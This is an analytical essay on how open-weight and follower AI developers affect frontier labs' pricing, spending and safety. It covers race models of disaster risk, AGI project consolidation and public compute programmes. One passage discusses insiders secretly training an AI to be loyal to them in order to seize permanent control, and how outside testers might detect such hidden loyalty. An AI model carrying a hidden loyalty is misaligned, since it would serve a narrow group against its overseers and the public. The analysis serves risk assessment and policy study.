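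There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents on the practice. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and such papers don't prove that anyone used fraudulent accounts.

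The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy is harder to establish. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in the matter. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that they have lobbied the US government for help against distillation and Chinese open-weight models.

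Developers can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the steps of a model's reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that hidden reasoning has become a problem for DeepSeek. But Chinese laboratories lost access to some rented chips at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of their recent trouble comes from these defences.

The surest way to prevent distillation is not to release the model, but that is expensive. If a developer delays a release by two months and followers catch up on their own schedule, it loses two months of premium, or $600 million in the earlier example. If followers need the model's answers to catch up, the delay sets them back two months too, and the developer earns the same income later. Holding a model back makes commercial sense only if the developer can use it in the meantime, perhaps for its own research or for a few trusted customers.

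Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model was about as good at building complete cyberattacks. Withholding Mythos Preview delayed wide access to that ability by months at most.

### Why companies give models away, and why some stop

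A developer without a lead can't charge a premium for its model, so it gives up relatively little revenue by releasing the weights, and the release can force the companies ahead of it to lower their prices. This helps explain why developers that are behind have released most of the strong open-weight models.

Meta had further reasons to give its models away. NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model* explained in 2024 that Meta, unlike Microsoft and Google, had no large cloud business through which to sell AI. It hoped free models would give it the kind of influence Google has through its Android phone software. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also resented having to build services under Apple's rules and didn't want to depend on another company's platform again. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving away a model didn't undercut its revenue.

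In July 2025 Zuckerberg became more cautious about sharing models. He said some models were getting too large for most outsiders to use, and that Meta was debating whether sharing them would mainly help competitors, according to বং-সময় সংবাদ's *মার্ক জুকারবার্গ কি ওপেন সোর্স এআই -তে ফ্লপিং ফ্লপ করছে?*. He also mentioned safety. In April 2026 Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model.

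Meta then partly reversed course. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model derived from Muse Spark. The weights of an 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark followed in October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Alexandr Wang of Meta cited security and performance as the reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

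The new licence also protects Meta by keeping other large companies, including cloud companies, from freely reselling Muse Spark. Meta now gives away this model, its second-best, but according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, any business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access.

Chinese developers have followed a similar path for somewhat different reasons. DeepSeek's success with R1 encouraged others to release weights, and Baidu cited that success when it opened its ERNIE 4.5 model. Openness also attracts investors' attention. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI reports that its stock-market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

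Government policy also plays a part. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidised compute help developers survive heavy losses. The committee, whose members want tougher measures against China, considers this a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But a company selling below cost to gain market share would behave in much the same way.

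Some Chinese developers have started to look for more income. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing many others. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. The supply of free models could shrink as the companies behind them catch up, because they would then be able to charge higher prices for their best models.

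### Have followers changed how much the leaders spend?

Competition from followers has not visibly slowed the leaders' spending. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, apparently because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. But Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, as Epoch had projected. OpenAI planned to triple its compute budget in 2026. Even Meta, while giving models away, expected capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion that year.

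It is harder to show that followers have made the leaders spend faster. Spending that stays on its earlier trend is no evidence that they have, and growing customer demand or competition among the leaders could explain the increase. Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs predicts that spending will rise in such a market even without open-weight models.

Chinese competitors give American companies a political argument for pushing ahead. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, American companies can cite a competitor six months behind as a reason to keep spending.

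Cheap models could still slow the leaders later by cutting off their money. Matsuoka calculates that the planned data centers will pay for themselves only if demand for tokens roughly doubles every year for four years and premium prices hold up. He estimates a 25% chance of a crash in which AI models become cheap commodities. So far, followers have affected the leaders' prices and choice of models to release more than the leaders' spending.

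## Would more developers make AI development safer or more reckless?

Competition from followers might also change how careful the leading firms are. Researchers have mostly studied this with mathematical models of a race, and in most of these models adding competitors makes a disaster more likely. But a newcomer may have to be close to the leader to have much effect, and the models leave out the danger that the winner gains too much power.

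### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

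The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

μ sets how much ability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is 1, the weakest team can match the most able team by dropping all its precautions while the most able team keeps all of its own. If μ is 10, dropping all precautions closes only a tenth of the gap.

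Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were roughly in this position in 2013, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

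s × e / μ = 1/n

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own victory dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The formulas give the following chances of disaster.

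| μ | e | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

The danger falls when teams are less hostile and when capability matters more. It is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger, and reduces it only where μ is 6 and each team knows just its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

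### How close does a competitor have to be?

All the teams in the table draw their capability from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely to win as anyone else. Pooled training is far from giving newcomers an equal chance, since the pooled run that produced Covenant-72B used about a three-thousandth of the compute that GPT-6 Astra probably used.

The version in which everyone knows everyone's capability is more useful here, because companies can test each other's released models. In that version the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-placed team:

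leader's safety = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1

With e at 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a newcomer enters 0.2 behind the leader, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the newcomer enters 0.8 behind, nothing changes. In this model, a pool that stays far behind neither does harm nor changes the leader's behaviour. If it got close to the frontier, as its advocates hope, it would make the race more dangerous.

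There may be only a few teams that compete to build artificial general intelligence first. Naudé and Dimitri (2019), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, model a winner-takes-all contest in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. Only the most competitive teams take part in this contest, so the researchers expect the number of teams to stay small. But pools and open-weight developers have entered the AI industry without much chance of coming first, probably because they want other rewards, such as tokens or customers who don't need the best model. Because they don't expect to win the race, they have less reason to cut corners for it.

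Newcomers that do care about winning could be more reckless than the leaders. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants' choices also depended on their opponent's previous move. A game is weak evidence about companies, which face legal and reputational risks that the players don't. But the result fits the version of the race in which each team knows its own capability, where weaker teams choose less safety.

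An essay in Lawfare argues that AI competition is not a race, because it has no finish line and knowledge leaks so quickly that a company racing ahead often speeds up its competitors. The short leads at the frontier and the weak network effects of AI products support this view. If coming second is not much worse than winning, e is lower, and in the no-information case halving e cuts the five-team risk from 80% to 60%. But a company that believes there is a finish line will still race, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.

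Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing companies release too early when being first brings a large advantage, but may instead wait to learn from their rivals' experience. Early release is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar. Wider access through open-weight models could increase that similarity, because many developers would build on the same few models.

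### What happens when developers are added

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single choice about safety and has no budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. The companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In this model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, each company puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

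Above a certain number of companies, each would expect to lose from achieving AGI, yet they all keep racing. Dziuda, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy, explains that a company that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster that a rival caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Below that number, giving every company more resources can make AGI safer, because the companies can do more safety work as well as move faster, but above it, extra resources increase the risk. Wider access to compute could therefore help or harm, since it might both give existing developers more resources and bring in new ones.

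Pooled training doesn't divide up the resources that OpenAI and Google already have, though. It adds machines from elsewhere. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies something closer to this, because each laboratory keeps its own compute when another one joins. The laboratories choose how much compute to spend on making AI more capable during a period in which AI increasingly does the research itself. Working more slowly gives safety research time to catch up. A laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if that reduces the total hazard, which is the monthly risks added up, by at least:

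N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly loss from waiting. κ sets how quickly a head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. The first term grows with N because a laboratory gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but takes into account only 1/N of the danger it adds. The second term grows with N because each laboratory has more rivals to take the prize from.

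| Situation | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Share of compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four laboratories racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

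The direction of these results is more credible than their size. Gan took the 75% starting risk from another group's worked example and chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. When Gan starts from 25%, a common rule still lowers the risk, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race.

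Gan also assumes that the industry's total danger at any given pace is the same however many laboratories there are. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead, the existing ones may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, for up to five laboratories.

### Would publishing everything stop the race?

In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added. They would voluntarily slow down to the pace of the common rule.

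That result depends on the leaders publishing. As long as they keep their best research private, they can still compete for the prize, whatever an open pool releases. Gan adds that delaying publication gives a laboratory a head start for the length of the delay, and that foreign rivals can also use published findings. An open pool could lead the leaders to publish only if it became so good that they no longer benefited from secrecy.

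A company could also slow down on its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Going by Gan's figures, the effect would be limited. When one of three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three.

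Agreement is easier to reach when there are few developers. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Gan expects it not to slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. But if audits led each laboratory to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories would race faster. A future agreement could include a pool only if somebody had the authority to sign for it and make its contributors comply.

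Developers also have to know whether the others are keeping to an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams' knowledge of each other increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, which seems more realistic because companies make decisions about speed repeatedly. In one pattern it examines, the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Gan notes that such restraint is harder to sustain when companies hide their capabilities. A pool that reports its progress publicly would at least be unlikely to surprise anyone.

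### When does cheaper compute make AI safer?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine wider access in its most familiar form, a lower price for compute. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and β and α set how quickly the results improve with more compute. θ measures how much harder it is to make a model safe as its performance rises. Safety is expressed as odds, so s = 9 means a 9 in 10 chance that the developer causes no disaster. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance of all developers.

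If lower prices let a developer buy m times as much compute for both purposes, its safety changes by a factor of:

m^(α − θβ)

Cheaper compute therefore makes a group of identical developers safer if θ is less than α/β, and less safe if θ is greater. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster buys four times as much compute for each purpose. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 93%. If θ is 1.5, it falls to 86%.

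Nobody has a good measurement of θ. Jensen and colleagues mention earlier evidence that language models trained to be helpful and those trained to be harmless improve similarly as they get larger, which would suggest that safety can keep up. But that evidence dates from 2022 and is about harmful answers, not whether people could keep control of a far more capable system.

### Helping the leader or the laggard

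Public compute and donations don't lower the price for everyone equally. Jensen and colleagues considered two developers, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and halved the price of compute for one of them.

If safety gets much harder as performance rises, the safest choice is to subsidise neither the leader nor the laggard. If one must be subsidised, the leader is the better choice, because a larger lead relieves some of the competitive pressure on it and lets it spend more on safety. Subsidising the laggard narrows the gap and gives both more reason to cut corners.

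If performance and safety don't conflict much, helping the laggard can be better than helping the leader. Both developers are then willing to spend on safety, but a bigger lead would push the laggard to neglect it to keep up. The laggard's neglect matters when any developer can cause a disaster. When only the winner can, helping the leader is better in nearly every case, including some where higher performance makes safety easier.

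The model also has a result that counts against wider access. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster as small as one wants, provided that a disaster would leave the developers worse off. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about speed and spend heavily on safety. Smaller subsidies can increase the risk. Jensen and colleagues point out that the result requires the developer to value speed only as a way to beat its rivals. If it also wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake, it might keep hurrying after the others had given up.

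When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the developer that takes safety most seriously works if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its competitors do. If the difference is small, the subsidy can backfire, so a pool that is slightly more careful than OpenAI or Anthropic isn't necessarily a good recipient.

Pools resemble the laggard in this model, since they have much less compute and waste some of it. But the model exaggerates the threat they pose. With β at 0.5, an otherwise equal developer with a 200th of the leader's compute would still win about one race in 15. The model also has no entry or exit, although pooled training is mainly meant to bring in new developers. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims by computer at selected values instead of proving them. Their results are more useful for judging discounts to existing developers than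 for predicting the effect of a new pool.

### Ordinary accidents and paying customers

Most AI failures are less severe than the ones in these models. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency could lose business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies failures of this kind and leaves out catastrophes.

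In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. Accidents cost the firms money, so they have reason to pay for extra safety training. The provider can pay for it too, and its work benefits all the firms at once. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is:

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the firm collects, and n is the amount the provider has. The power ρ is less than 1, because the provider's general data help a firm less than data about its own business. Better training can reduce the part of the cost that depends on b but not the part in a. Each firm aims for a certain total, T, and adds whatever the provider's work leaves undone:

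k = T − n^ρ, or zero if the provider has already done more

Competition among the firms affects safety in two ways. The firms spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer firm has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. But adding firms reduces each one's profits, which lowers T. The provider may spend too little on safety, because its negotiated fees give it only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms.

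Tsoy then adds other providers, the threat of a new one, or an open-weight model. Any of these gives the firms a better alternative, so the original provider must lower its fees. But an extra unit of safety work still brings it the same extra income, so it spends as much on safety as before. In this model, followers can force down prices without making the products less safe.

This holds only if the provider stays in business. If a newcomer could match its safety work, a provider that charged subscriptions and had the same bargaining power as its customers would need at least three customers to make a profit. If customers could switch between providers without any trouble, the providers would undercut each other until none made a profit. Tsoy also assumes that AI lowers the firms' costs only a little, so no firm can use it to drive the others out of the market.

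Firms that switch to an open-weight model can end up less safe. Suppose a firm wants a total safety level of 4, and its current provider's safety work contributes 9. The firm adds nothing and benefits from all 9. If it switches to an open-weight model that starts at 1, it adds 3 and stops at 4.

Covenant-72B resembles the open-weight model in this example because nobody earns fees from it that would fund more safety training. Tsoy's firms bear the losses from their own accidents, whereas a criminal who uses Covenant-72B for fraud doesn't bear the harm and has no reason to prevent it.

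### One AGI project or several?

In the race models, any outcome without a disaster counts as a success, whoever wins. But an AI that works exactly as its owner wants could still be dangerous if the owner used it to take power.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson and Hadshar consider whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects into one. A single project would have more resources than any separate one and no competitors with the expertise to expose misconduct. It could keep its best systems for itself because it wouldn't need to sell them to stay competitive. It would also probably work more closely with the US government. In the worst case, a small group could use the AI to seize permanent control. Its members might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, and few outsiders would be able to find out.

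The government could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last, because a very powerful project could ignore them. A company with rivals, however, has to keep selling good products to survive, with or without such rules.

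Several projects can also check one another. They have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may compete to build safer products, if customers want them and can tell which are safer. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge, but their model leaves out these effects.

Merging Western AI projects into one would end the race among Western companies, although teams inside the project could still compete. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining all the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, and pausing would be politically difficult if the public had supported the Western project in order to beat China. A single project would be easier to protect from theft, but foreign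 spies would also try harder to break in.

Davidson and Hadshar are very unsure whether merging AI projects into one would be good or bad, but they tentatively think it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Their view partly depends on their estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who started from Gan's 75% would have much more reason to accept a single project. But Gan's figures also suggest that merging isn't the best way to slow the race, because the risk is 6% for three laboratories under a common rule and 53% for two that race. If governments could enforce such a rule, they could reduce the danger without giving one organisation all the power.

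Davidson and Hadshar argue for several strong projects instead of one, which is different from arguing for hundreds of weak ones. A pool with a tiny fraction of the leader's compute couldn't restrain the leader through competition. Small developers could still help by training people who know how to examine a model. If each outside group had a 20% chance of discovering a model's hidden loyalty, three groups working independently would find it about half the time, and ten would find it 89% of the time. They would need access to the model, but not the compute to train one like it.

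Wider access has benefits apart from restraining the leading developers. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. Owners of private data, such as recordings from cars, might also let a pooled model learn from their data without handing the data to a company.

### Seeing, stopping and correcting a model

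Large data centers are hard to hide. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest training runs used well over 100 megawatts of power, about as much as 80,000 households use. Few companies own sites of that size, so a government can find out who is training the most capable models, require those companies to run tests, and order them to stop training if necessary.

Gan (2026) notes in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to distinguish safety research from research that makes AI more capable. A rule that sets aside compute for safety would therefore be difficult to enforce, even on a few large companies.

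When thousands of people in many countries train a model together, it is also harder to say who is responsible for it. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network whose participants coordinated everything themselves might leave a government with nobody to hold accountable and no obvious way to intervene. Existing pools are far from that because they still depend on their organisers.

Correcting a finished model is also difficult once people have downloaded its weights, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can fix or withdraw it for everybody. The difficulty applies to every open-weight model, however many parties trained it. Kryś and colleagues point out that running such a model on a large scale still takes specialised chips, usually in data centers, so governments keep some control after the release.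 They would lose some of that control if networks of volunteers became good at running large models too.

Kryś and colleagues propose judging decentralised AI by the risk it adds to what already exists. By that standard, Covenant-72B adds very little risk, because companies have released much stronger open-weight models. A pool near the frontier would add more, especially if those companies had stopped releasing their best models by then.

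Regulators would also have fewer options with a pool. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises safety spending whether it applies to the AI provider or to the firms that use the provider's AI, although too strict a standard can drive the provider out of the market. If a pool has no provider to inspect, regulators can act only on the firms, and would have to inspect many of them instead of one company.

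Outside scrutiny is the main advantage to weigh against these problems. Anyone can test an open-weight model for faults that its developer missed or concealed, and public training data make some of those faults easier to trace. Outsiders know much less about closed models. Even the White House accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

But pooled training doesn't guarantee scrutiny. Under Long's Protocol Learning scheme, nobody would hold the full weights, so outsiders could test the model's answers but couldn't inspect the model itself. A developer that trains a model in its own data center could let independent experts examine the weights there. That would provide much of the scrutiny of an open release, and the developer could still withdraw the model if the experts found something dangerous.

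## Can governments and donors supply enough compute to matter?

Public or donated compute avoids many of the problems of pooled training, because one organisation can put the machines in one place and everyone knows who is responsible for the model. The amount needed depends on the aim. Sponsors tend to group three aims together: giving researchers access to machines, building a capable model that anyone can use, and matching the leading companies. But the last costs thousands of times more than the first.

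### The main programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions access to computers, data and models that public agencies and companies contribute. It has involved more than 400 research teams, 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is now making the programme permanent, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will receive $35 million over five years to run its operations center. NSF says the center will coordinate the organisations that provide machines, run the programme's website and train users, so it will probably spend little of the money on chips.

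If the full $7 million a year went to renting chips, it would cover about 230 to 320 of them full-time, at the $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour that Infobae assumed. OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 amount to $7 million roughly every 75 minutes.

California is planning a public cloud computing cluster, called CalCompute, but has not built it. Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, provides for a consortium to design the cluster and report by January 2027. The cluster would preferably be set up within the University of California.

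India subsidises chip rental instead of building a public machine. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years that also covers skills training, data and startups. The mission pays part of the price when researchers, startups and public bodies rent chips from approved private companies. By late 2025 these companies were offering about 38,000 chips, at an average subsidised price well under a dollar per chip per hour. Some were weaker than H100s, so the total in H100-equivalents was probably lower.

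The European Union has the largest plans. It already has 19 "AI factories", centers that offer small companies and startups free support and access to public supercomputers. The most powerful of these computers, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, according to the *Tender Specifications* (2026) of EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers. The tender invites companies to build up to seven much larger "gigafactories", four medium-sized and three large, for about €30 billion in public and private money.

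| Programme | Public money | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $35 million over five years for the operations center | Depends on partners' contributions | Unknown | Academic and nonprofit researchers |
| CalCompute | Planning stage | None yet | 0% | Researchers and public-interest projects |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion, including other work | Up to 38,000 | Up to 2% | Startups, researchers and public bodies |
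| JUPITER | EU and German budgets | 24,000 | 1.4% | Scientists and European companies |
| EU gigafactories, first phase | At least €2 billion | At least 220,000 | 13% | Mostly commercial customers |
| EU gigafactories, full size | Up to about €10 billion | At least 600,000 | 34% | Mostly commercial customers |

The last two rows make Europe look stronger than it is, because they compare machines that don't exist yet with what OpenAI had a year ago. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that construction should start in 2027 and that each site may take up to 18 months to open. Most of the first phase will therefore probably arrive in the second half of 2028. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, much more slowly than it has been growing, OpenAI would have almost 10 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028, and the first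 phase would be about 2% of that.

### How much of a gigafactory would be public?

Governments won't own the gigafactories. Private consortia will pay to build and run them, at an estimated €4 billion to €5 billion each, and the EU and national governments will buy computing time over five years. In the first phase the EU has set aside €100 million for each medium-sized site and €200 million for each large one, and member states must at least match it. That makes about €2 billion for all seven. At an assumed price of €2 an hour for an H100-equivalent, this would buy:

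€2 billion / (5 years × 8,760 hours × €2) ≈ 23,000 H100-equivalents

That is only about a tenth of the minimum first-phase capacity, and slightly less than JUPITER has today. At €1 an hour it would be a fifth. The governments also want software and support included, which will push the price up.

Between 40% and 50% of the initial purchase will go on ready-made AI services, such as access to existing models, rather than training. These services suit public offices and small companies without AI specialists. For an exceptionally large training run, the operators are only required to offer an undivided block of machines on a "best-efforts basis".

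Other customers will use the remaining capacity, and the tender allows hyperscalers to buy some of it. Hyperscalers can commit early to buying large amounts of time, which makes a site easier to finance. The services they sell from the site can be exempt from most of the rules meant to keep the gigafactories under European control, although the operator must still screen their users. Some of the new capacity could therefore go to the companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

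The full-size gigafactories are also far from certain. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, about €1 billion has been committed so far, which is the EU's share of the first phase. The EU's contribution to the second phase, up to €4 billion, depends on its next long-term budget. Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium-sized ones to February 2027 because some governments needed more time to approve their share (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

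### Research access is cheap

Research access is the easiest aim to meet. JUPITER serves hundreds of projects. If 300 of them shared it equally, each would have 80 chips, which could do about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP in a year at 30% of their peak speed. Training Covenant-72B took less than that, so a project with an average share of one European supercomputer could in principle train a larger model than any known pool has. The actual allocations are surely very uneven.

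Useful research often takes much less compute. Open Athena, the nonprofit behind the open model Marin, reports that a related project trained a 1-billion-parameter DNA model competitive with the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2, using about 1,980 times less training compute. A few hundred chips can also support a lot of work on testing and understanding finished models.

Researchers still can't test new methods at the largest scale. Giving a few hundred university teams more chips also gives a leading developer little reason to change its plans. The developer may even benefit, since it can hire the people those teams train and use the methods they publish.

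### Marin 535B

A capable public model costs more, but a single rich donor can still afford to fund one. The best example is the 535-billion-parameter Marin model, which a team of ten is training on compute from Jensen and Lori Huang's foundation. The project used to run on chips that Google lent it. For this run, the team rewrote its software for Nvidia chips at the cloud company CoreWeave (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*).

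The planned 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1,050 H100s three months at 30% of their peak speed. At Infobae's prices, renting that many chips would cost roughly $6 million to $8 million, about a year of NAIRR's operations budget. The cost could be higher, because models that use only some of their parameters for each token tend to run chips at a lower share of their peak speed. Salaries and earlier experiments would add to the cost.

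The team trained much smaller models and measured how their prediction error fell as training compute increased. It then extended the curve 300-fold and published a forecast of the big model's result on Paloma, a collection of texts used to test how well a model predicts the next word. An earlier Marin model, with 129 billion parameters, had finished within 1% of such a forecast. Anyone can check the forecast against the public training logs, whereas frontier developers do similar work in private.

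Pretraining was due to finish on 1 December 2026, and results don't seem to be out yet. In early September, a couple of weeks into the run, Hall called its progress "almost boringly" good. The system was recovering from hardware failures by itself, and the error was following the forecast. That is decent evidence that a small team can handle a run of this size. However, a good score on Paloma wouldn't show that the model is useful, and the model still needs post-training.

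Marin also shows that donated chips are not enough by themselves. When the project had one full-time employee, he trained a 32-billion-parameter model partly on spare chips that Google could take back at any time. The model's prediction error kept jumping, and he had to change its design and move to a more stable set of machines before he could finish.

The new model will probably be well behind the frontier. Its planned compute is slightly more than half of what DeepSeek-R1 used and about a 600th of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, though better methods should make up part of the difference. Customers can already download Chinese models that trail the best closed ones by six or seven months, so Marin is unlikely to push prices down. It is more valuable for research, because the team also publishes its data recipe and copies of the model from different stages of training, which most companies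 that release weights don't share.

### Domyn's trillion-parameter model

Europe is trying to build a public model on government machines. In February 2026 the European Commission offered one team up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The team had to propose an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn with Germany's Fraunhofer research institutes. Its model must cover all 24 official EU languages.

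By November the consortium had tested a design with 952 billion parameters, of which the model would use 33 billion for each token. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, explains that the model was difficult to train on JUPITER, which engineers had designed for science in general. A model this large has to be split across hundreds of chips, but data moves between a graphics chip and its neighbouring processor 36 times as fast as it moves between groups of four chips.

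The consortium's first version processed only 90 tokens a second on each chip. It then rearranged the calculation that updates the weights, so that the chips had to exchange much less data. It also moved intermediate results out of the graphics chips' crowded memory into that of the neighbouring processors, over the fast link, and fetched them back when training needed them. Together with other changes, this raised the speed to about 1,300 tokens a second per chip, on 384 chips:

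384 chips × 1,300 tokens × 86,400 seconds ≈ 43 billion tokens a day

At that rate, 384 chips could process the 18 trillion tokens planned for Marin in about 14 months, compared with more than 16 years at the original speed. Other users of public machines can copy the improvement because the consortium contributed its changes to free software. But the tests measured only speed, so it is not yet known how good the model will be.

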